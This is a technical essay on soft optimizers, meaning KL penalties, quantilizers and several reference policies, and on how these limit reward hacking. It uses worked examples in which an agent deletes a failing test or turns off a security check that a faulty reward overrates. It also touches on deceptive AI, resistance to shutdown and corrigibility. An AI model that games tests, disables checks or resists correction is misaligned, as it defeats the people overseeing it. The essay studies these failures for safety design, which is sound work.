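# Soft optimizers anchored to several reference policies: when agreement between references makes an agent safer

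## Soft optimization and the role of the reference policy

A soft optimizer is an agent that increases its expected reward within a limit on how far it may depart from a reference policy. The reference policy is a way of behaving that the designers already have some grounds to trust, such as a statistical model of what people do in the same job, or a language model before it was trained on rewards. Chatbots are ordinarily trained this way. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes that modern pipelines maximize a reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model. AI safety researchers are also interested in the method because it offers some protection when the reward is wrong. Some proposals use several reference policies at once, in the hope that an agent held to all of them will be safer than an agent held to one. Whether it will be safer depends on what a single reference does.

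### Why hold an optimizer back

Designers can rarely specify everything they want from an agent, so the reward they give it only approximates the real goal. A strong search tends to find plans that the reward overrates. Suppose an agent can choose among 10,000 plans, and the reward is accurate for all but one, a harmful plan that wrongly gets the highest score. Picking a plan at random would select the harmful one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, but an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan would always select it.

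Real agents have done this. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, cite an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and got a high score while losing every race. The general pattern, in which a measure stops tracking what it measured once someone optimizes it, is called Goodhart's law. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, list four mechanisms behind the law. The most relevant here is extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the agent out of the range where reward and goal were correlated, and mild optimization may give no warning of this.

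An agent also cannot work out from the reward alone where the reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues proved a version of this in terms of regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the true reward function. They showed that if any true reward and any corruption of it are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image in which good and bad are swapped but the agent observes the same rewards, so whatever it gains in one world it loses in the other. The agent therefore needs some outside assumption. For soft optimizers, the assumption is that the reference policy is reasonably safe.

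### Measuring departure from a reference

A policy is a probability distribution over actions, or over whole answers in the case of a language model. Its support is the set of actions to which it gives more than zero probability. To keep the agent's policy π near a reference ρ, designers need a measure of how far apart the two are, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / ρ(a) )

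The sum runs over all actions a, and actions the agent never takes add nothing. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, but it is not symmetric. The form above, with the agent's policy first, is reverse KL. Forward KL, or KL(ρ ‖ π), puts the reference first and averages over actions drawn from the reference.

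An example with two actions, "ask" and "delete", shows why the direction of the KL divergence matters. Suppose the reference always asks, while the agent asks 90% of the time and deletes 10% of the time. Reverse KL is infinite because it contains the term 0.1 · ln(0.1/0). Forward KL is only ln(1/0.9), about 0.105 nats, because it averages over the reference's actions and the reference never deletes. Now suppose the reference chooses evenly between the two actions and the agent always asks. Reverse KL is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and forward KL is infinite. Reverse KL therefore puts a moderate penalty on dropping part of the reference's behavior and an infinite penalty on adding anything the reference never does, which is the asymmetry a cautious designer wants.

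The prohibition is absolute only if the reference policy's probability of deleting is exactly zero. If the reference deletes once in a million times, an agent that deletes 10% of the time incurs a KL penalty of about 1.06 nats, which a large enough reward will outweigh.

### The best policy under one penalty

A designer who charges the agent for reverse KL gives it the objective

J(π) = Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

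where r is the reward and β, the penalty strength, is the price in reward of one nat of divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, begin with the case of no penalty. The best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. A language model trained to that point would produce one text and nothing else, and it would do so even if the reward were perfect.

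For β above zero the best policy has a closed form. Multiply the reference by an exponential of the reward, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

τ(a) = ρ(a) · exp( r(a)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ ρ(a) · exp( r(a)/β )

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(a) = β · ln( τ(a)/ρ(a) ) + β · ln Z. Put this expression in place of r(a) in the objective. The terms in ln ρ(a) cancel, which leaves

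J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ τ)

The first term does not depend on the agent's policy π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals τ, so the optimal policy is τ, which is the reference policy tilted toward reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

A smaller β makes the same reward difference shift the odds between two outputs further. *GARDO* (2025) gives these odds under the optimal policy as the odds under the reference times exp(reward difference/β). In the earlier example of 10,000 plans, if the reference chooses evenly among them and the reward is 1 for each sound plan and 2 for the harmful one, the optimal policy picks the harmful plan about once in 3,700 tries at β = 1. That probability rises to 1.5% at β = 0.2 and 69% at β = 0.1. A larger error in the reward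 also raises it through the same exponential. At β = 0.2, increasing the harmful plan's reward from 2 to 3 raises its probability from 1.5% to 69%. Only a plan outside the reference's support has zero probability regardless of its reward.

A KL penalty limits how far the agent moves but does not correct its direction, and in practice it has helped less than the formula might suggest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty yields more proxy reward at a given KL distance than stopping training at that distance, but no more true reward.

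*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) turned the same algebra into a training method, DPO, that aims at this optimum without a separate reward model. The data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled with the one a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, makes the probability of preferring the first answer a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. DPO replaces each reward with β · ln( π/ρ ) + β · ln Z. Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same Z, so Z cancels, leaving a formula that depends only on the model and the reference. Training adjusts the model so that this formula gives high probability to the choices people made, which means raising the probability of preferred answers, relative to the reference, by more than that of rejected ones. On models of up to 6 billion parameters,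 DPO matched or beat the usual reinforcement learning in summarization and single-turn dialogue.

### Quantilizers

A KL penalty penalizes an agent for deviating from the reference, while a quantilizer puts a hard cap on deviation. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the agent ranks actions by expected utility, then chooses at random from the top n percent of a trusted distribution. If q is that fraction, the agent imitates the reference at q = 1 and approaches the best action in the reference's support as q shrinks toward zero.

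The appeal of the design is a guarantee with a very short proof. Call the quantilizer's policy Q. Every action inside the top fraction gets probability ρ(a)/q, every action outside it gets zero, and an action that straddles the boundary gets whatever is left over, which is no more than ρ(a)/q. So Q(a) ≤ ρ(a)/q for every action. Now take any cost c(a) that is never negative, multiply both sides by it, and add up over all actions:

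Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ ρ(a) · c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference. This bound holds even if the cost is unknown and however much the reward overrates a costly action, because the quantilizer uses only the ranking of actions by reward. In the example with 10,000 plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 draws from the best 100 and picks the harmful one 1% of the time. This is exactly 100 times the reference's rate, so the bound can be tight.

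Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the most reward of any strategy that guarantees the same bound on expected cost. If an agent gives some action a probability above ρ(a)/q, a cost function concentrated on that action could break the bound. Within this cap, the agent gets the most reward by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does. If the agent takes an action to which the reference gives zero probability, the possible loss has no limit. The weakness of the KL penalty is that it penalizes the logarithm of π(a)/ρ(a), whereas expected cost grows with the ratio itself. The χ² divergence penalizes the square of the ratio, and *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with showing that it gives guarantees that a KL penalty cannot.

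The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the condition that cost is never negative, meaning that the things the reward leaves out can only make an action worse than it looks. If ordinary actions carry large hidden harms that are canceled by large hidden benefits, a quantilizer can keep the harms and lose the benefits. According to *when to use quantilization*, if hidden benefits have no limit but hidden harms do, either plain maximization or plain imitation gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee.

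Experimental results have been mixed. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, when the real aim was to keep moving; in another, a pinball player could score without end by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained by reinforcement learning gamed the reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. But the quantilizers did worse than plain imitation of the human demonstrations in two of the three tasks, and their one substantial win over imitation was with the hopping robot at q = 0.01. One of the losses was in pinball, the only task where the guarantee strictly applied. The guarantee limits the damage relative to the reference but does not ensure an improvement on it.

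Repetition weakens the guarantee further. An agent that quantilizes each of n decisions separately can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by (1/q)ⁿ, which is a million when q = 0.1 and n = 6. The bound on each decision therefore gives little protection against harm that comes from the combination of decisions.

### What the agent inherits

Both guarantees are relative to the reference. If sampling from the reference leads to disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000. If the reference's rate is one in 50, the bound on the probability is 2, which rules nothing out. The KL optimum inherits faults in another way. It keeps answers that earn the same reward in the same proportions as the reference, so training does not correct a fault that the reward cannot detect. Neither agent can take an action that the reference never takes,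 even if that action is safe and useful.

Safety therefore depends on where the reference comes from, a question that Demski and Garrabrant raise and leave open. The obvious source is a model trained on human behavior. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers prompting a language model to write as a good person with a task to do, and points out that the model may instead write as someone who only thinks he is good. Asking for greater ability, or filtering harder, moves the agent toward outputs that are rarer under the reference and less like the ones that gave reason to trust it. These include the plans of a deceptive AI posing as a capable human. According to the post, a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model exactly to the extent that it is more powerful. One commenter considered this trade-off minor compared with the chance that the training data were never safe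 to begin with. That seems the more serious worry, since no choice of q or β can fix unsafe data. A learned reference can also go wrong in situations that its data did not cover.

People discuss combining several layers of such caution in the context of corrigibility. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown. An agent with almost any goal has an incentive to resist both, because it will achieve less of that goal if someone switches it off or changes the goal. A soft optimizer whose reference is the conduct of people who stop when told to stop would rarely resist, because resistance is rare under the reference. But the guarantee again only limits resistance to a multiple of its rate under the reference, and it may not last. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it modifies itself or builds other agents. Adding more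 layers seems like a natural way to address these weaknesses.

The effect of several layers depends on whether they apply in sequence or at the same time. If developers reset the reference to the current model after each round of training, every round multiplies the policy by another exp(r/β), and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that k rounds should have the same optimum as one round with the weaker penalty β/k. (In its experiments, resets still gave more true reward than a single stage, which the paper attributes to the dynamics of training.) Sequential layers therefore weaken the penalty for moving away from the original reference. Simultaneous penalties strengthen it, but two penalties toward the same reference, with strengths β₁ and β₂, are equivalent to one penalty with strength β₁ + β₂. When the references differ, the optimum is a reward-tilted geometric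 mixture of them, in which any one reference can rule out an action. What does an agent gain from several soft-optimization layers, each with its own reference, that it would not gain from a larger β toward one good reference?

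## What several penalties add up to

Squared distances show simply how several penalties combine. Suppose one penalty is the squared distance of a number x from 0, and another, equally weighted, is its squared distance from 10. Their average is (x² + (x − 10)²)/2, which equals (x − 5)² + 25. Together they pull x toward 5, which was the target of neither penalty, and add a constant of 25 that no choice of x can reduce. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) uses a regression with this kind of penalty, which pulls the coefficients toward several targets, as an analogy for training a language model with several references.

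KL penalties combine the same way, except that the average is taken over the logarithms of the probabilities. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if one reference gives an action zero probability, the average is minus infinity, whatever probabilities the other references give it.

### From several penalties to one

Take k references, ρ₁ to ρₖ, and give each its own penalty. The agent's objective is

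J(π) = Σ π(a) · r(a) − β₁ · KL(π ‖ ρ₁) − … − βₖ · KL(π ‖ ρₖ)

Let β be the total strength β₁ + … + βₖ, and let wᵢ = βᵢ/β be the weight of reference i. The combined penalty is then β times the weighted average of the divergences.

Every divergence in that average contains the same term, Σ π(a) · ln π(a), and only the part with ln ρᵢ(a) changes from one reference to the next. A weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a weighted product, so

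Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ ρᵢ) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / m(a) ), with m(a) = ρ₁(a)^w₁ · … · ρₖ(a)^wₖ

Here m(a) is the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities that the references give to action a. The right-hand side looks like a KL divergence, but the values of m usually add up to less than 1, so m is not yet a probability distribution. Call their total G and divide by it. The result, g(a) = m(a)/G, is the geometric mixture of the references. Putting G · g(a) in place of m(a) gives

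Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ ρᵢ) = KL(π ‖ g) − ln G

and the objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · KL(π ‖ g) + β · ln G

The last term does not depend on the policy. The rest is the objective for a single penalty, with g as the reference, so the best policy has the form derived earlier:

τ(a) = g(a) · exp( r(a)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ g(a) · exp( r(a)/β )

Several penalties have the same optimum as one penalty toward the geometric mixture of the references, with a strength equal to the sum of theirs. This holds exactly for any number of references and any strengths.

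Most of this algebra is older than its use in language models. Statisticians call the geometric mixture a logarithmic opinion pool and use it to merge the forecasts of several experts. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) states as a theorem that the pool minimizes the weighted average of reverse KL divergences, and *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) credits the result to a 2009 paper by Abbas. Adding a reward to the objective only reweights the pool. Even so, the first method for training language models with several penalties used an approximation instead of the exact solution. According to Wu and Echarghaoui, Le and colleagues found the objective hard to solve directly and optimized a lower bound, which replaces the geometric mean with a harmonic one.

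The exact solution also works with DPO. The two answers in a DPO comparison have the same G, so it cancels along with Z. This avoids having to compute G, which is infeasible for a language model because it means summing a product of probabilities over every possible answer. The result is a weighted average, over the references, of the usual log-ratios between model and reference.

### An example with four actions

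Suppose a software agent finds a failing test and has four options. Reference 1 imitates programmers at one firm, who often delete inconvenient tests. Reference 2 imitates programmers at another firm, who rarely delete tests but often turn off the security check that causes the failure.

| Action | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Geometric mixture | Arithmetic mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fix the code | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.544 | 0.450 |
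| B: ask a colleague | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.422 | 0.350 |
| C: delete the test | 0.199 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.100 |
| D: turn off the check | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.017 | 0.100 |

Both mixtures weight the references equally. The geometric mean for action A is √(0.5 · 0.4), or about 0.447. It is 0.346 for B and 0.014 for each of C and D. The four values sum to G = 0.822, and dividing each by G gives the geometric column. The arithmetic column is the average of the two references.

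The geometric mixture fixes the code more often than either reference does, because normalization redistributes the probability removed from C and D. It deletes the test 1.7% of the time, compared with 20% under reference 1, but this is still 17 times the rate under reference 2. A low probability under one reference therefore lowers an action's probability in the mixture, but not to that reference's level. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* gives a similar example: one expert assigns an event a probability of 0.001, another assigns it 0.5, and the pooled probability is about 0.03.

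We can also check the algebra on this example, with both penalty strengths set to 1. An agent that copies reference 1 exactly has a divergence of 0 from reference 1 and 1.07 from reference 2, so its total penalty is 1.07. An agent that follows the geometric mixture has a total penalty of 0.39, the lowest possible.

### The disagreement constant

The quantity −ln G measures how much the references disagree. It is the smallest average divergence any policy can have from them, and the geometric mixture achieves it. In the example it is 0.196 nats, which at a total strength of 2 gives the penalty of 0.39. −ln G is never negative because G is at most 1. This bound holds because a geometric mean cannot exceed the corresponding arithmetic mean, and the arithmetic means add up to 1. G equals 1 only if all the references are identical. If no action has positive probability under every reference, G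 is zero, every policy has an infinite penalty, and the problem has no solution.

The constant doesn't affect a single decision in a fixed situation, because it lowers every policy's score equally, but it can matter over a series of decisions. Suppose an agent is penalized at every step, with a total strength of 1, and can enter either a situation where the references disagree by 2 nats or one where they agree. The first situation lowers the agent's score by 2 extra units of reward whatever it does there, which gives it a reason to choose the second. A single reference never has this effect, because the agent can always avoid the penalty by imitating it. Several penalties are therefore exactly equivalent to one within each situation, but over a longer task they also discourage the agent from entering situations where its references disagree.

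Dividing by the constant G raises the probability of every action that survives, and raises it more when the references disagree more. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that the log-probability the geometric pool gives to any outcome is at least the average of the log-probabilities its members give it, and presents this as a reason to rely on the pool. That is a good reason for a forecaster, because the pool predicts whatever happens at least as well as its members do on average. But an agent acts on the probabilities, and dividing by G raises those of harmful actions by the same factor as any others.

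In an extreme case, reference 1 takes one sensible action 99.9% of the time, and reference 2 takes a different sensible action 99.9% of the time. Neither ever takes the other's preferred action, and in the remaining 0.1% of cases both make the same serious mistake. The mistake is the only action they have in common, so the geometric mixture makes it every time. Here G is 0.001 and the disagreement is 6.9 nats. A designer who monitored the disagreement would notice the problem in advance, but the penalties don't prevent it, since the optimal policy is the same whatever the constant is.

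The same comparison of means also bounds the expected harm. For any nonnegative cost, the expected cost under the geometric mixture is at most 1/G times the weighted average of the expected costs under the references. In the four-action example 1/G is 1.22, so imitating the mixture is at most 22% more harmful than picking one of the two references by a coin toss and imitating it. In the extreme case 1/G is 1,000, and the mixture reaches that limit. When the references mostly agree and their faults differ, the harm is far below the bound, as with actions C and D.

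### Compared with a larger β toward one reference

More penalties could matter because they increase the total strength or because they change the reference. Comparing agents at the same total strength separates these two effects. Suppose the reward wrongly gives 1 for deleting the failing test and 0 for everything else. The table shows how often the best policy then deletes the test.

| Total strength β | Reference 1 only | Reference 2 only | Both, weighted equally |
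|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 0.16% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.27% | 4.5% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 13% | 72% |

With a single penalty of strength 1 toward reference 1, the agent deletes the test 40% of the time. Adding a second penalty of strength 1 toward the same reference lowers this to 29%. Adding it toward reference 2 instead lowers the rate to 2.8%, so most of the improvement comes from using a different reference. No value of β toward reference 1 alone brings the rate below 19.9%, because reference 1 itself deletes tests that often.

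Reference 2 alone would do even better on this error. But if the reward overrates turning off the security check instead, the columns for the two references swap and the last column stays the same. The stack helps a designer who does not know which reference has the relevant fault. At a total strength of 1, an agent anchored to one reference chosen by coin toss takes the overrated action 20% of the time on average, compared with 4.5% for an agent anchored to the stack. But with little total penalty, as in the bottom row, a reward error of the same size makes the agent delete the test 72% of the time, even though reference 2 almost never does.

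So, for a single decision, several KL penalties act as one penalty, whose reference is in general different from each of the original references. Training with the same total strength against a single model that imitates their geometric mixture would produce an identical agent. The extra references add information about which actions to distrust, but this is useful only to the extent that the references don't share the same faults. They also do not necessarily improve training. Wu and Echarghaoui tried seven references and found that six of them, each used alone, generally gave higher accuracy than any way of combining all seven.

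A duplicate reference adds no information. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that splitting a member of the pool into copies and dividing its weight among them leaves the pool unchanged, because the exponents add up to the original weight. But a designer who doesn't know that two references are copies may give each one full weight. If reference 1 enters the example twice, so that there are three equal penalties, the geometric mixture deletes the test 4.1% of the time instead of 1.7% and turns off the check 0.7% of the time. Two language models trained on much the same data could skew the mixture in the same way while appearing independent.

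### What every reference allows, and what any reference allows

Reference 2 deletes the test once in a thousand times. If it never did, the geometric mean for that action would be zero, and the optimal policy would never delete the test, whatever the reward or total strength. Likewise, if reference 1 never turned off the check, the optimal policy wouldn't either. With both actions ruled out, the agent would fix the code 56% of the time and ask a colleague 44% of the time, before any tilt from the reward. The geometric mixture covers only the actions that every reference gives some probability, which are called the support intersection.

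Language models rarely give an output a probability of exactly zero, because they compute the probability of each next word or word fragment with a function that always returns a positive number. Unless designers cut off the least likely outputs, every reference supports every answer and the support intersection includes everything the model could write, so the protection has to come from small probabilities.

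The intersection results from using reverse KL, and forward KL leads somewhere else. In forward KL the policy appears only in the term −Σ ρᵢ(a) · ln π(a), which is proportional to the reference's probability rather than to its logarithm. Averaging over the references therefore averages the probabilities themselves. The combined penalty is

Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(ρᵢ ‖ π) = KL(ρ̄ ‖ π) + a constant

where ρ̄ is the arithmetic mixture, the weighted average of the references. An action belongs to the support of ρ̄ if any reference supports it, so the arithmetic mixture covers the union of the supports. Razafindralambo and colleagues compare the arithmetic mixture to a logical "or" and the geometric mixture to a logical "and", and call the geometric one pessimistic, even dictatorial, because a zero from one member settles the matter. (*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*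 uses the names "forward" and "reverse" the other way round, so its formulas are a safer guide than its labels.)

Adding a reward gives a different kind of tilt. For actions in the union, the best policy under forward KL is

π(a) = β · ρ̄(a) / ( λ − r(a) )

with the number λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. At a total strength of 1, with the same faulty reward as before, the agent deletes the test 32% of the time, against 4.5% under reverse KL. Nor does forward KL keep the agent inside the union. Recall the reference that always asks and never deletes. If deleting earns 2, asking earns 0 and β is 1, the best policy under forward KL deletes half the time, because an action that the reference never takes adds no term of its own to the penalty. A designer who wants an agent that may do whatever any reference does, and nothing else, can average the references first and then apply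 reverse KL to the average. In the example that agent deletes the test 23% of the time.

The right direction of KL depends on what the distribution is for. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) uses both directions to merge several trackers' beliefs about a target's position. It calls reverse KL "zero-forcing", since the merged belief keeps only places that all the trackers consider possible, and forward KL "zero-avoiding", since the merged belief has to include any place that at least one tracker considers possible. Under reverse KL, a tracker that wrongly rules out the target's true position would make the whole team lose the target. When the distribution is a policy, however, leaving out an action loses whatever that action would have achieved, while including a harmful one may do irreversible damage. A cautious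 agent therefore has reason to use reverse KL, assuming that the remaining actions include a good one.

### Penalties applied together and layers applied in sequence

All these results assume that the penalties act at the same time, in one objective. Layers applied in sequence, each starting from the previous one's output, weaken the limit instead.

If the first layer has strength β₁ and the second pursues the same reward with strength β₂, their tilts multiply into a single tilt whose strength β satisfies

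1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂

This β is smaller than either β₁ or β₂. The gap between this and two simultaneous penalties can be very large. In the earlier example with 10,000 plans, an agent with a single penalty of strength 0.2 picks the harmful plan 1.5% of the time. With two such penalties at once it does so 0.12% of the time, and with two such layers in sequence 69% of the time. Each layer looks cautious relative to the policy it started from, but neither limits the distance from the original reference. (If the second layer pursued a different reward, the two tilts would add up to a mixture of both rewards, and a second reward that penalized harm could make the agent safer.)

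Resetting the reference during training also applies layers in sequence, but it works better than the formula predicts. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resets lead training to flatter regions, where small changes to the model alter its reward less and the reward model is more accurate. This helps with some reward errors but does not restore the limit on how far the agent can end up from where it started.

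Quantilizers in sequence behave in the same way. Suppose one quantilizer samples from the best fraction q₁ of a reference, and a second samples from the best fraction q₂ of the first one's output, ranked by the same reward. The second then samples from the best fraction q₁ · q₂ of the original reference. Two quantilizers that each keep the best 10% leave the best 1%, which weakens the guarantee from at most 10 times the reference's expected cost to at most 100 times. If two quantilizer caps apply together instead, the lower cap limits the probability of each action. In the four-action example, if both use q = 0.5, the agent can delete the test at most 0.2% of the time.

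Language model developers deliberately use the sequential version to get more optimization. Best-of-N sampling, a common way to improve a model's answers without further training, draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. An answer can be chosen only if it is drawn, so its probability is at most N times its probability under the reference. A quantilizer with q = 1/N imposes the same cap. *BOND* (2024) trains a model to produce best-of-N answers directly. It uses the fact that best-of-N sampling from a best-of-N distribution is equivalent to best-of-N² sampling from the original. After M rounds the effective number is N to the power M, so ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,024.

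The method trains the model toward the best of two samples from an anchor, and keeps moving the anchor to follow the model. In experiments with a fixed anchor, the reward stopped rising early, and sooner when the best was chosen from fewer samples. With a moving anchor, the reward kept rising, and so did the divergence from the original reference. *BOND* also tests an extra KL penalty toward the moving anchor. A stronger penalty made the model leave the original reference more slowly and gave it more reward for the same divergence. But because the anchor moves, the penalty limits how fast the model departs without limiting how far it goes. The final version of the method, which trained several of Google's open-weight Gemma models, has no fixed regularization strength. The paper presents this as an advantage over ordinary training, but it removes the reason to trust the result for someone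 relying on the reference for safety.

In another arrangement, the model first trains with a fixed penalty toward reference 1, then trains on the same reward with a fixed penalty toward reference 2 only. The optimum of the second stage is ρ₂(a) · exp(r(a)/β₂), rescaled, which does not depend on reference 1. A short second stage may preserve much of the behavior learned in the first, but the objective no longer penalizes the model for losing it.

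The three arrangements produce quite different agents. In the next table, every penalty has strength 1, and the faulty reward gives 1 to one bad action and 0 to the others.

| Arrangement | Best policy, before rescaling | Deletes the test, if the reward favors that | Turns off the check, if the reward favors that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both penalties at once | √(ρ₁ · ρ₂) · exp(r/2) | 2.8% | 2.8% |
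| First layer uses reference 1; second layer uses the first layer's output | ρ₁ · exp(2r) | 65% | 0.7% |
| First stage uses reference 1; second stage uses only reference 2 | ρ₂ · exp(r) | 0.27% | 40% |

Only the first arrangement protects against both errors. With the sequential layers, actions that have zero probability under reference 1 stay at zero, since multiplying zero by any tilt gives zero. But these layers double the effect of the reward on all other actions and don't use reference 2. When the second stage uses only reference 2, an action that the first stage made impossible can return if reference 2 gives it a nonzero probability. To keep the protection from reference 1, designers have to leave its penalty in the second stage's objective and keep computing the probability of the model's answers under both references.

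## How strong one reference's veto is

A reference can completely veto an action only by giving it zero probability. If the probability is merely small, a large enough reward can outweigh it, and so can another reference that favors the action. Language models almost always give small probabilities rather than zeros, so the safety of an agent anchored to several of them depends on how strongly a small probability counts against an action.

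### Exact zeros and small probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. A token whose logit is 20 below that of the most likely token is about 500 million times less likely, but still possible.

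*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) notes that the optimum gives zero probability to any response that even one reference gives zero probability. Softmax references with a shared vocabulary give every response some probability, so none of them can rule a response out completely.

The remaining veto is graded. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which assumes throughout that every distribution is strictly positive, points out that adding weighted logits and applying the softmax is the same as logarithmic pooling. So for a single token, the geometric mixture of two equally weighted references is the softmax of their average logits. If one reference puts a token's logit 20 below the alternatives and the other puts it level with them, the mixture puts it 10 below. The token is then about 22,000 times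 less likely than the alternatives, compared with about 500 million times under the first reference alone.

Developers who want a true zero have to insert it themselves. In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy (2025) tried both kinds of veto on the same problem. They wanted to test a large language model's financial forecasts on past data, which is misleading if the model has memorized what happened next. They trained one small model on material to forget and another on material to retain, and compared the two at every token. In one version, the large model's logit for a token falls in proportion to how much the "forget" model favors it over the "retain" model. In the other, the k tokens with the largest gap get a logit of minus infinity, and so a probability of zero.

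Both versions significantly reduced the model's tendency to name real takeover targets it had memorized, but the test didn't reward the model for naming them. With a strong enough reward for doing so, an optimizer could overcome the graded penalty but not the hard version, which gives the tokens it removes zero probability. The drawback of the hard version is that it removes k tokens at every step, even when fewer than k are objectionable.

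### The price of a vetoed action

The strength of a graded veto can be expressed in units of reward. Recall the software agent that finds a failing test. Reference 1 gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.199 and 0.001 to fixing the code (A), asking a colleague (B), deleting the test (C) and turning off the security check (D). Reference 2 gives them 0.4, 0.4, 0.001 and 0.199. Setting the optimal policy's probabilities for A and C equal, and solving for the rewards, gives

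r(C) − r(A) = Σᵢ βᵢ · ln( ρᵢ(A)/ρᵢ(C) )

Deleting the test is as likely as fixing the code when its reward advantage equals the sum of the references' log-ratios, each multiplied by the strength of that reference's penalty.

| Penalties | Reward advantage that makes C as likely as A |
|---|---|
| Reference 1 only, strength β | 0.92β |
| Reference 2 only, strength β | 5.99β |
| Both, strength β/2 each | 3.46β |
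| Both, strength β each | 6.91β |

With the total strength fixed at β, anchoring the agent to both references protects less against C than anchoring it to reference 2 alone, because half of the strength goes to reference 1, where the penalty for C is small. If both penalties have full strength, the total penalty for C is only 0.92β higher than under reference 2 alone. The designer could get the same increase by raising the strength of the penalty toward reference 2 by 15%.

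The reason to use both references is still that the designer may not know which error to expect. If the reward overrates D instead, the price is 6.21β under reference 1 alone and 0.70β under reference 2 alone, while the figures for the two combined don't change.

Adding more references weakens the veto further. Suppose one reference considers C a million times less likely than A, and all the others consider the two equally likely. If a fixed total strength β is divided equally among the references, the penalty on C relative to A is 13.8β when the strict reference is alone, 6.9β when it is one of two, and 1.4β when it is one of ten.

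### A bound on whole classes of action

Designers usually worry about a class of actions, such as every way of tampering with a test, rather than one action. Let E be such a class, which probability theory calls an event, and let ρᵢ(E) be the total probability that reference i gives to it. Hölder's inequality states that, for weights that add up to 1, a sum of weighted geometric means is at most the weighted geometric mean of the sums. Applied to the actions in E, and divided by the normalizer G of the geometric mixture g, it gives

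g(E) ≤ ρ₁(E)^w₁ · … · ρₖ(E)^wₖ / G

The proof uses the same comparison of means that showed G to be at most 1. Divide each reference's probabilities inside E by their total, ρᵢ(E), so that they form a probability distribution over E alone. Let G_E be the sum of the weighted geometric means of these smaller distributions. It is at most 1, and equals 1 only if the references distribute their probability within E identically. Multiplying the totals back in gives an exact formula:

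g(E) = ρ₁(E)^w₁ · … · ρₖ(E)^wₖ · G_E / G

Replacing G_E by 1 gives the bound. So the important factor is how well the references agree inside the event compared with overall.

Let E contain both C and D. Each reference tampers 20% of the time, so the mixture's tampering rate is at most 0.2/0.822, or 24%. Its actual rate is 3.4%, because the references tamper in different ways, which makes G_E only 0.14. If both put their whole 20% on the same kind of tampering, G_E would be 1, G would rise to 0.994, and the mixture would tamper 20.1% of the time, slightly more than either reference.

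The mixture's probability for a single action, g(a), is never below the smallest ρᵢ(a), which is the strictest reference's probability for that action. This is because a weighted geometric mean is at least as large as the smallest number in it, and dividing by G can only increase it. But the mixture can give a whole class of actions much less total probability than any reference does, as it does with tampering.

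When only one reference gives the whole class a low probability, the bound is weak. If one of two equally weighted references gives E a probability of one in a million and the other often chooses it, the bound is about 0.001/G. With ten equally weighted references, if one gives E that same probability and the other nine often choose it, the bound is about 0.25/G. Optimization also loosens the bound. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, the optimal policy can make E up to exp(R/β) times as likely as the mixture does, where β is the total strength.

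### The veto in opinion pooling

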